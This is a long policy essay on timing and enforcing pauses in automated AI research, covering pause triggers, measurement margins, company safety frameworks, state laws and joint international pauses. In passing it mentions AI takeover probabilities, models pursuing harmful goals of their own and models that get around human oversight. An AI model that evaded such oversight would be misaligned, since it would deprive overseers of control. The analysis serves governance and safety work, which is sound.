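Companies may also accept a pause rule more readily before they know whom it will hurt. If two companies are equally likely to automate their research first, each can expect the rule to be as likely to protect it as to restrain it. Once one of them has pulled ahead, the same rule would require it to give up an advantage it already has. Some of this uncertainty had gone by late 2026, since Anthropic knew that its own research had sped up. But the leading American companies' public models were still close enough that none could be sure of staying ahead.

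Finally, people still do much of the work that a pause has to stop. They can notice a breach, report it or refuse to take part. Fist and Khan, of the think tank IFP, describe an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Employees have this influence because the companies need them, and will lose some of it as AI takes over their jobs. The companies also come to rely on their AI agents, which makes stopping more disruptive, as OpenAI found in July.

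A short early halt can also serve as a rehearsal. The 2026 halts probably set OpenAI back a few weeks at most, and the company learned which work it could stop quickly and where the freed computing power went. It is better to learn this before a month's pause means losing several months of progress.

### The case for waiting

Stein-Perlman's series of posts *Slowing AI* argues that time is worth more during "crunch time", shortly before companies deploy dangerous models. By then, safety researchers have more capable models to help them and a better idea of what the dangerous ones will look like, and governments and companies take the risk more seriously. Companies can also take on the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a particular model safe, only once that model exists. Stein-Perlman admits that it is unclear how large the difference is, even for a single goal such as technical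 research.

Evidence is growing that AI can help with safety research. Fist and Khan cite an Anthropic experiment in which models proposed and tested ideas on an open safety problem. Over similar periods of five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. But this was a single problem with a measurable score. Much safety research has no such score, and a company can't safely hand that work to AI if it can't judge the results.

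The value of a late pause therefore depends heavily on what it covers. A company that stops capability research but lets its best model work on safety gets the help that makes waiting worthwhile. Stopping all use of the model, as OpenAI largely did in September, brings the greater disadvantages of a late pause with few of the benefits.

Waiting is also risky if AI can do capability research before it can do safety research. Suppose full automation of capability research comes six months before AI can do most safety research. By Forethought's median estimate, a company that waits for AI's help with safety would make about as much progress before pausing as it would have made in two years at the pace before automation.

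The most direct argument against an early pause is that a company can't use the same lead for a later pause unless it rebuilds it. Stein-Perlman thinks government policy usually has the opposite effect, because a rule that slows AI today would make similar rules more likely in future. But a temporary ban on training runs above a certain size holds back the leaders while others catch up, whereas a higher price for computing power slows everyone by roughly the same amount.

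In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worries that an early pause could also use up goodwill. If it doesn't seem to have prevented anything bad, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse the next one. There is a little evidence against this from 2026, when OpenAI halted work again within weeks of its summer restrictions and Anthropic adopted its own limits in November. But OpenAI's halts were short and followed visible incidents, so people might react differently to a long precautionary one.

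### Could an early pause cause a faster jump?

The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* makes a more technical case against pausing early. It models capability as the sum of training spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each has limited room to grow, which the post calls an overhang. In the model, very fast progress, or takeoff, begins when the sum reaches a fixed level.

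Because that level is fixed, holding back one source means the others must supply more before takeoff. If a pause stops software research while companies keep buying chips, takeoff starts later but with more software improvements still to find. Automated researchers can find those much faster than anyone can build data centres. Each company also has more chips by then, so it can run more copies of a model as soon as training ends. In the post's model, spending 100 times as much on training allows ten times as many copies, which do about three times as much research.

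The post simulates faster early spending, not a pause, but argues that a pause on software would have similar effects. If companies use up the room for more spending three times as fast, the peak speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year, or from 24 to 52 with the extra copies included. Even the lower speeds would carry software past the most distant ceiling in Forethought's range in under a year, so only the direction of the effect is informative. The post calls the numbers illustrative and says that the model may greatly overstate the effect of running more copies. The model also ignores the safety research people could do if takeoff came later.

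The scope of the pause can reverse the result. If a company stops its largest training runs but continues software research, it uses up more of the software improvements before takeoff, which should slow the peak. But if it has kept buying chips, it could start a much larger run on the day the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, which gives a more modest estimate of the danger, the developer has four times the chips after a year's halt and does the same research twice as fast. People would then have half as long to react to each advance, which could undo part of the year's benefit. Limiting chip purchases during the pause would avoid this, but it would also remove the catch-up that keeps an early pause from setting the developer back much.

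### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom makes the most developed case for pausing late. In his paper, he considers only the interests of people alive today, who will die of other causes if nobody builds superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing and disease. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. That comparison is between launching now and never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting can be better than either, and the best delay in years is

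delay = (1 ÷ s) × ln(p × (m + s) ÷ (m − n))

Here p is the risk of catastrophe at the start, and s is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m today, at 0.025, and n after a successful launch, at about 0.0007. If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these delays:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
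|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The break-even rule applies here too, with deaths during the wait as the harm. The number of deaths per month stays roughly constant, so the best time to pause depends almost entirely on when safety research is most productive. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) has a similar rule, which Bostrom summarises as waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background risk.

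Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after a company has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), when researchers can examine the real system and use it in their own work. He doesn't define AGI but treats it as the stage before full deployment. In his model, very rapid safety progress, which he calls a safety windfall, lasts weeks to months. Fast progress then lasts about another year, after which the gains get smaller.

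Suppose safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year before AGI and halves it in the first three months afterwards. A month of safety work removes about 0.9% of the remaining risk before AGI and about 21% during those three months. The benefit rises more than twentyfold, which exceeds even the 16-fold rise in cost at the top of Forethought's range.

In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause starts once AGI exists and lasts from a few months to a few years. Speeding up development before then is sometimes worthwhile. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario where AGI would normally take five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years from the start.

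He also models a company that doesn't know how risky its system is and tests it as safety work proceeds. The company does better if it launches when the tests look good and waits when they don't than if it fixes a date in advance. But the tests are crude. A system with a 20% chance of catastrophe passes three in a row about half the time, and one with a 10% chance about 73% of the time, so three passes barely distinguish them. The tests would catch a system with an 80% chance, though, since it passes all three less than 1% of the time.

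Competition limits how long a company could delay on its own. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leader to use its lead to pause, because this needs no new enforcement body and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he notes that leads are only a few months long. Most of the delays in the table are much longer.

### Objections to Bostrom's timing

Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. His objection applies more to the paper's case for reaching AGI quickly than to its case for pausing afterwards. The case for reaching AGI quickly depends heavily on whose interests count. In a preface to the forum version, Bostrom says he left out the impersonal perspective, which includes people who may never be born, and that it would matter for an overall judgement.

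Including future generations makes the best delay much longer. Suppose avoiding extinction is worth a hundred times as much to them as to people alive today, and that nothing except AI threatens them. If the starting risk is 20% and halves every year, the best delay rises from 2.6 years to about 9.5. Someone who accepts these assumptions still has reason to pause when safety research is most productive, but much less reason to rush to that point.

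The windfall is also an assumption, since Bostrom chose the rates of safety progress to explore the possibilities and nobody has measured them. If dangerous flaws remain hidden until a system is powerful enough to act on them, studying the real system may help less than he expects. His model also treats the launch as a single decision that somebody can postpone. In automated research, the dangerous step may happen inside the company, when it lets the system build its successor. If so, a company that delays only the public release has already passed the point where Bostrom wants it to stop.

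Bostrom says his analysis supports no particular policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work might move to less careful developers or to the military, or a temporary pause might become permanent.

### A plan with two pauses

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal, combines an early pause with a late one. It describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that the transition should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

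Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the timetable of the scenario, which the group calls Plan A.

| Year | What happens in Plan A | Stage of research automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Both countries stop new training runs and start inspecting each other's data centres | About a year before AI research would have become fully automated |
| 2030–2035 | Research resumes in the open, at a controlled pace | AI improves up to the level of top human experts |
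| 2035 | Capability growth stops | AI matches top experts in every field, including safety research |
| 2040 | A careful move towards superintelligence begins | People trust AI with much more of the work |

The first pause, in 2029, gives the countries time to find each other's chips and install monitoring equipment, which automated researchers can't do for them. The second, from 2035, gives them time for safety research, and by then they have AI systems expert enough to do it. Most of the delay therefore comes when Stein-Perlman and Bostrom would expect each month of it to be most useful.

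In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains why it doesn't stop for fifty years. The agreement might collapse, as arms-control treaties have. A country might have hidden about 1.5% of its chips, and the group behind the plan calculates that these would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. And as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training might eventually fit on equipment too small to find. All three risks grow with the length of the pause, so even a late pause has to end before they become serious.

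The group also compared the plan with what a leading company could do by itself. In figures that Hamamoto reports, Lifland gives a 25% chance of avoiding an AI takeover if companies race at nearly full speed (a transition of about 1 year), 40% if the leader uses part of its lead for safety (1.1 years), and 72% under Plan A (6 years). Using the lead adds 15 percentage points in about one extra month, while Plan A adds another 32 points over nearly five more years. Taken literally, these figures make the first extra month far more valuable than later ones, as Bostrom's windfall would. But the three plans also differ in how much effort goes into safety and who oversees it, and Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers.

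The plan's dates are already doubtful. It puts the first halt in 2029 because it assumes that AI research would become fully automated in 2030. By November, every forecaster in the group expected AI that makes human researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. If they are right, a halt in 2029 would come roughly two years too late. The plan's order of events could still work, but only if governments tie the halt to what AI can do rather than to a date.

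Political support may come too late as well. Hamamoto reports that five of the authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3% to 15%. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expected most people to reduce it to a few sentences, starting with the idea that AI development should slow down. That summary leaves out the timing, which is the plan's biggest difference from a call to stop now.

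### Is "before automation" still possible?

It is too late for Anthropic to pause before partial automation, because AI was probably already making its progress 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast in autumn 2026. If Anthropic paused in December 2026, the pause would take effect when automation was already substantial. A company further behind might still be closer to the start of automation.

A developer could undo part of its speedup by doing research without AI. If Anthropic now makes two months' worth of progress at its old pace every month, giving up AI would lose it 0.6 to 0.9 of those two months, less than half the loss from a complete halt. Better models would no longer speed up research, but people would keep improving the models. Staff who have reorganised their work around agents might at first be slower than they were before they used them.

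Nobody knows when AI research will be fully automated. The AI Futures Project expects it in months rather than years, while METR's February model forecasts 99% automation around 2032. A company that wants to stop just before full automation should plan for the shorter estimate, since missing that point would be worse than preparing too early.

The early and late cases conflict less if a company promises to pause well before it does so. It can make the promise while the future ranking of developers is still uncertain and its staff still have influence, then use its lead to pause when a month of safety research is worth more. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes Anthropic's call in June for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". That wording keeps a later pause possible without requiring one now.

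*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) applies the same idea to governments. It argues that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while building the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in its 23 recommendations. Their goals include more transparency about automated research and faster development of technology for verifying what companies do. Much of this work takes time, which is a reason to start it early even if the pause comes late.

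A commitment made now could still cover several steps that companies haven't taken:

- letting AI choose research directions without human approval
- letting a model train its successor without people reviewing the work
- using a much more capable model for capability research before outsiders have tested it
- starting a training run large enough to produce such a model

It could also reserve computing power for safety research during the pause and require the company to practise stopping. The pause would need a trigger that the company can measure in time, because at the speeds expected after full automation, even a few weeks' delay could use up months of progress.

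One of IFP's goals is to extend the American lead over China to give the United States more time to manage these risks. A reader objected that this could mean speeding up the same research that the plan might need to slow. The objection holds if the lead comes from faster capability research, because that also brings full automation closer. It is much weaker if the lead comes from keeping model weights secure and limiting rivals' access to chips, since a leader can do both without speeding up its research.

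## Writing a trigger and making it hold

A company that promises early to pause later will lose much more progress by pausing then than it would have lost when it made the promise. Suppose a company would give up at most three months of progress at the old pace for the safety work it could do in a one-month pause. At Anthropic's speed in autumn 2026, it would lose two months of progress by pausing. The pause would be worthwhile, so the company can sincerely promise to pause once AI has fully automated its research. By then, on Forethought's median estimate, it would lose four months by pausing, and would do better to break its promise.

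It will keep the promise only if breaking it brings a large enough penalty, such as a fine, lost customers or the resignation of key staff:

penalty needed = (cost of pausing − benefit of pausing) ÷ chance that the breach comes to light

| Company's pace when the pause falls due | Cost of a one-month pause | Penalty needed if a breach is sure to come out | Penalty needed if the chance is one half |
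|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 2 | none | none |
| 4 times | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 times | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 times | 16 | 13 | 26 |

The penalties are also measured in old-pace months, so a penalty of 1 has to hurt the company as much as losing a month of progress at the old pace. If the benefit of pausing rises with the cost, the company needs less pressure to keep its promise. A company that counts only its calendar lead loses one month of it by pausing at either date, so it has more reason to break the promise only if its lead has shrunk.

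A company can also withdraw its promise before the pause falls due. If it sees a 50% chance that it will ever have to pause while research is moving at four times the old pace, withdrawing saves it, on average, half a month of progress at the old pace. A mild penalty would be enough to prevent this, but revising a policy document may carry no penalty.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The best-known promise of this kind was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Anthropic described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If a model was about to reach the next capability level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause.

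Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how the exceptions to Anthropic's promise to pause grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the promise.

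The old policy had two thresholds for automated research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model did so, the company had to argue that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. According to its update log (Anthropic, 2026), the company decided on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later.

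A company might behave this way to avoid keeping a promise that was about to constrain it, or because it had found its own rule unworkable. Anthropic gives the second explanation, arguing that if one company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training would not have helped anyone, and that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

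Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave further reasons. He said a voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies, which were meant to push companies to build safeguards and to test practices that governments could later require. The next level would have required security against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could achieve that in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He also doubted that anyone could write down in advance when a unilateral pause would be wise, because that depends on the political climate and what evidence others find convincing.

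Critics replied that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite its promise whenever it likes, and that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. They also objected to the idea that a cautious developer has to keep up with reckless ones, since a developer that matches their speed is no longer cautious. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic would have drawn public scrutiny by breaking the old promise, but will draw much less by publishing a report in which it admits to high risk and justifies going ahead. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they still prefer an open withdrawal to a promise it would not have kept.

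Karnofsky's most useful argument for anyone writing a trigger is that Anthropic's old policy gave the people judging the evidence a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. Such a finding could oblige the company to take very expensive measures. This is a good argument against letting a company judge its own trigger, but a weaker one for having no trigger, because an outside judge would not face the same pressure.

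Anthropic has also paused some work without having promised to. Version 3.1 says the company can still pause whenever it sees fit, and in November it delayed pretraining its next model. But that delay is for six weeks, and the old promise covered pauses of any length.

### Two years of progress in one

Version 3.0 replaced the two research thresholds with one, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Under Greenblatt's exponents, doubling a company's research labour would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth, so a model would reach the threshold much earlier under the second reading.

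Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first reading in April. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, because computing power and software efficiency each triple, then at double the rate it grows 81-fold. Anthropic compares the actual rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation must plausibly account for much of the difference. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

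Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, makes the threshold harder to meet in two ways. Progress must now also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period the company saw before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. The policy also requires that the trend "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could lead" to it.

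Suppose that a shortage of chips would have halved Anthropic's rate of progress, and AI brings it back to normal. Under version 3.1, this counts as AI doubling the rate, so the company has crossed the threshold, but under version 3.4 it has not. Anthropic reasons that progress in such a case might stay steady, while the threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. The newer wording also more closely reflects how much progress a pause gives up, since a month's pause in this example loses only a month of progress at the old pace.

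Anthropic does not have to stop when a model crosses the threshold. Its plans at that point include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. If it redacts a risk report on such a model so heavily that readers can't judge the conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see what it removed.

### Conditions that depend on a lead

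Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in an appendix to version 3.4. They apply once the company has, or is about to have, what it calls a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| "Clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
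| "Strong evidence" that every rival with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Too little to tell | To use its best judgement |

The promise in the second row depends on what rivals can prove. Separately, if a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily a delay.

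Anthropic's promise leaves out a close race against a careless rival, the case in which Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. By the logic of the two-period example, this makes the rest of the promise easier to keep. But leading American companies have usually been only a few months apart, and their best models may be unreleased. Anthropic could rarely have clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, so the first promise may seldom apply.

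The policy doesn't define "significant", and the length of a pause depends heavily on whether the lead is measured in time or in effective compute. Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a follower on the same path, and both are running at a multiplier of 5. If a significant lead means at least two calendar months, the leader can pause for one month. If it means at least twice the follower's effective compute, the leader can pause for almost two and a third months, because at that speed effective compute doubles in three weeks. At the old pace, a three-month lead would be less than a factor of two, so the leader would not have to pause at all.

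### The other two frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels. The table uses the April 2025 version of that framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Framework and level | Threshold for research automation | Response |
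|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace the whole research staff, or progress doubles largely because of AI | Security, monitoring and reporting; delay only in the cases in the appendix |
| OpenAI, High | Equivalent to giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
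| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety argument before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with still stronger security; development may go on hold if safeguards fall short |

OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to a pause trigger, but its speed test would be met very late. A company that has run at five times its 2024 pace for three months has already made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, could be met sooner, although people would have to agree on what counts as one. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

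OpenAI has already had to apply the Critical level to hacking. On 1 September 2026, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level, and OpenAI released the model the same month with stronger safeguards. Because OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate, it can end a halt as soon as it approves its own. It was also already rewriting its rules. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite followed evidence that Astra was nearing the Critical threshold. OpenAI was tightening its controls at the time, so the rewrite need not weaken them, but it is another case of a company changing its rules just as they begin to apply.

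### Choosing what to measure

A research speed multiplier is the metric closest to the danger that Anthropic's threshold describes, and among the hardest to measure. A trigger based on an uncertain quantity has to specify who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the trigger is a doubling and the estimate is METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The company continues if the central estimate has to reach 2, or if assessors have to be nearly sure that the figure is above 2. It must pause if it has to show that the figure is below 2.

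Measures of capability are quicker to read because they don't require anyone to estimate what would have happened without AI. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies agree on limits based on log-perplexity. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports his observation that transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics began to appear below a score of about 0.8. But log-perplexity can't show whether a model is safe, and it largely misses the effects of reinforcement learning.

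An event is the easiest trigger to check. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, for example, starts whenever the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. This requires judging whether a model counts as an advance, but not estimating a growth rate. The drawback is that the wait is the same length whether the model is harmless or dangerous.

### How early to set it

The company keeps making progress between the moment a model passes the trigger and the moment the work stops. The trigger has to sit below the level the company wants to avoid by at least

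margin = multiplier × (time between measurements + time to measure + time to decide and stop)

Suppose measuring takes three months, about as long as METR's eleven-week assessment, and research runs at five times its old pace. If the measurement starts the moment a model passes the trigger, the company makes 15 months of progress at the old pace before it has the result. If the company starts a new measurement only every three months, a model can pass the trigger just after one begins, and the necessary margin doubles to 30 months.

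| Total delay | Margin at multiplier 1 | At multiplier 2 | At multiplier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 old-pace month (1.2-fold) | 2 (1.5-fold) | 5 (2.6-fold) |
| 3 months | 3 (1.8-fold) | 6 (3.2-fold) | 15 (18-fold) |
| 6 months | 6 (3.2-fold) | 12 (10-fold) | 30 (316-fold) |

These margins assume that the speed multiplier stays constant. If it rises steadily from 5 to 8 during a three-month measurement, the company needs a margin of 19.5 months of progress at the old pace instead of 15. On the log-perplexity scale, 15 months of progress at the average rate from GPT-4 to GPT-6 lowers the score by about 0.04, so a company that wanted to stop before reaching 0.76 would have to set its trigger at about 0.80.

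Anthropic's first policy had a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year at the old pace, that buffer covers more than nine months, but at a multiplier of 5 it covers less than two. In 2024 the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, and it dropped the requirement.

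Anthropic also relaxed its testing schedule that year, after finishing one round of tests three days late and concluding that a three-month interval led to rushed work. The new rule called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after pretraining. Under the compute rule, assessments come sooner when research speeds up, since a fourfold increase takes about seven months at the old pace and six weeks at a multiplier of 5. The six-month interval is fixed, so at that multiplier it would allow 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace between assessments.

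Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, and the information in them can be 30 days old when they appear. If the company finds that an unreleased model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Outside reviewers also get about 30 days to comment. If automated research makes progress five times faster, each 30-day period allows about five months of progress at the old pace.

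The drawback of a wide margin is that the company stops at a level that may be safe. At a multiplier of 5, if it allows three months for a measurement and the assessors finish in one, it stops ten old-pace months of progress short of the level it meant to avoid. It could do without the margin by halting at the start of every measurement, but each three-month halt would give up 15 old-pace months.

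A less disruptive design uses two steps. The company checks a rough indicator every week, and a bad reading halts the riskiest work until assessors have finished a full study. The company therefore makes a long halt only after a bad reading. If each reading takes a week, the longest delay is two weeks, and the margin is a little over two months of progress at the old pace. OpenAI has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, so stopping the work needn't add much to the delay, almost all of which comes from measuring and deciding.

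### Who decides and what ends the pause

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. If the case for going ahead rests largely on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must also approve. Since April, the trust has been able to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

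At both companies, people with a stake in the result can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they can also change the threshold. Anthropic's board approves amendments to the policy after consulting the trust, and version 3.4 was the fifth in less than five months. A company that wanted its promise to last could require the trust's consent to any weakening, or a delay of several months before a weaker version takes effect. But at a multiplier of 5, the delay would have to be long compared with the time between the trigger and the dangerous level. Otherwise, the company could start amending the policy as soon as it saw the trigger approaching.

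A pause can end on a set date, when the company meets a safety condition, or when its lead runs out. Anthropic's November delay combines a date with a judgement about progress. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That leaves him free to resume before the safety work is finished, or to keep waiting after rivals have overtaken the company.

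A safety condition gives staff a target, but someone has to be able to tell when they have met it. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use, though OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration for AI. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, since work stays stopped until the argument is good enough, and the outcome depends heavily on who judges it.

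Under Anthropic's promise for the case in which it leads, a pause can end when the company has a strong safety argument or when it loses its lead. The second condition keeps the company from having to wait while a rival overtakes it. It also means that the pause could end with the safety problem unsolved and a rival close behind, when the temptation to hurry is strongest.

### What could make a promise bind

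In the two-period example, outside pressure can work by raising the penalty for a breach or by making a breach more likely to be discovered. American state laws raise the penalty a little and do more to increase the chance of discovery.

| Law | Main duties for large frontier developers | Can it stop development? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No |
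| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No |

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and $1 million per violation in California. Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since May 2025, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fines alone would not change a decision about months of progress, although a public finding that a company broke the law could cost it much more.

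California's duty to follow a published framework does not reliably make a voluntary trigger legally binding, because a company can amend its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their legal commitments in separate documents from the policies discussed here. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties in California and the European Union, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from models that get around human oversight, even though much of the danger of automated research arises before release.

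According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. These audits could show that a company had ignored its own trigger, but an annual audit would come far too late to enforce the trigger. If automated research makes progress five times faster, a company makes five years of progress at the old pace between audits.

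European law goes further and lets regulators order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to proceed with development only if they judge the risks acceptable. But the power to withdraw a model affects sales, and the developer is the first to judge whether the risks of its own training are acceptable.

Outside assessors inside a company can notice a breach much sooner than an annual auditor. Anthropic committed in September to giving such assessors the same access as an employee, and METR's staff have since started work there. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but bank supervisors work for authorities that can restrict a bank's business, while METR can only publish what it finds. If METR's presence raised the chance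 of discovering a breach from one half to near certainty, it would halve the penalty needed to make the company keep its promise, but someone else would still have to impose that penalty.

Published safety arguments have the same limit. They let employees, customers and governments see what a company claims, and they make it harder for the company to change course quietly. Anthropic must now show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees. But unless someone outside the company can reject the argument, the company can go ahead with a weak one.

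Both companies now say that voluntary measures aren't enough. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory tests that would cover automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November outline for a federal law, as Parekh summarises it, would let the government or licensed assessors block a model's release and its training inside the company. It would also stop models that reached capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's own waiting period.

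Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability is enough, because the incentives are misaligned. Courts award damages after the harm, and a company that expects a decisive advantage from a few months of progress may accept that risk. A power to block training could be used before the harm occurs. It would also bind every frontier developer in the country at once, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic gave as its reason for withdrawing its promise.

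## Arranging a joint pause when secret progress compounds

A national law would still leave developers abroad free to continue. A joint pause would cover every developer close enough to overtake the leader, in any country. If they all stop, none loses its position. But each has to trust the others to stop, and a developer that secretly continues makes more progress per month once AI does much of the research.

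### When everyone stops

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its follower and both are running at a multiplier of 5. If the leader halts alone for 12 months, the follower catches up after three months and ends up nine months ahead. If both halt for 12 months, the leader keeps its three-month lead and its capability share stays at 0.947. The leader gives up 60 months of progress at the old pace either way, and in the joint pause the follower gives up the same amount.

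The agreement has to include every developer that could catch up with a halted leader before the pause ends. For a pause of a few weeks, that might mean only the largest American companies. A 12-month pause probably has to include China's leading developers too, since the AI Futures Project thinks they would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

A joint pause also has to cover copying. Suppose the follower stops its own research but keeps learning from the leader's released models, at the rate in Gan's example, where half of the follower's progress came from copying. A lead of three months of progress at the old pace would shrink to 0.4 months by the end of the year, even though nobody had broken a ban on research.

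### A tenth of normal speed for a year

Now suppose that the follower promises to stop for 12 months but secretly continues at a tenth of its normal research speed.

secret progress = multiplier × share of normal speed kept × length of pause

A rival that secretly continues its research during the pause gains 1.2 months of progress at the old pace if the multiplier is 1, and 6 months if it is 5. Whether that threatens the leader depends on how the gain compares with the leader's advantage.

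| | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's secret progress | 1.2 old-pace months | 6 old-pace months |
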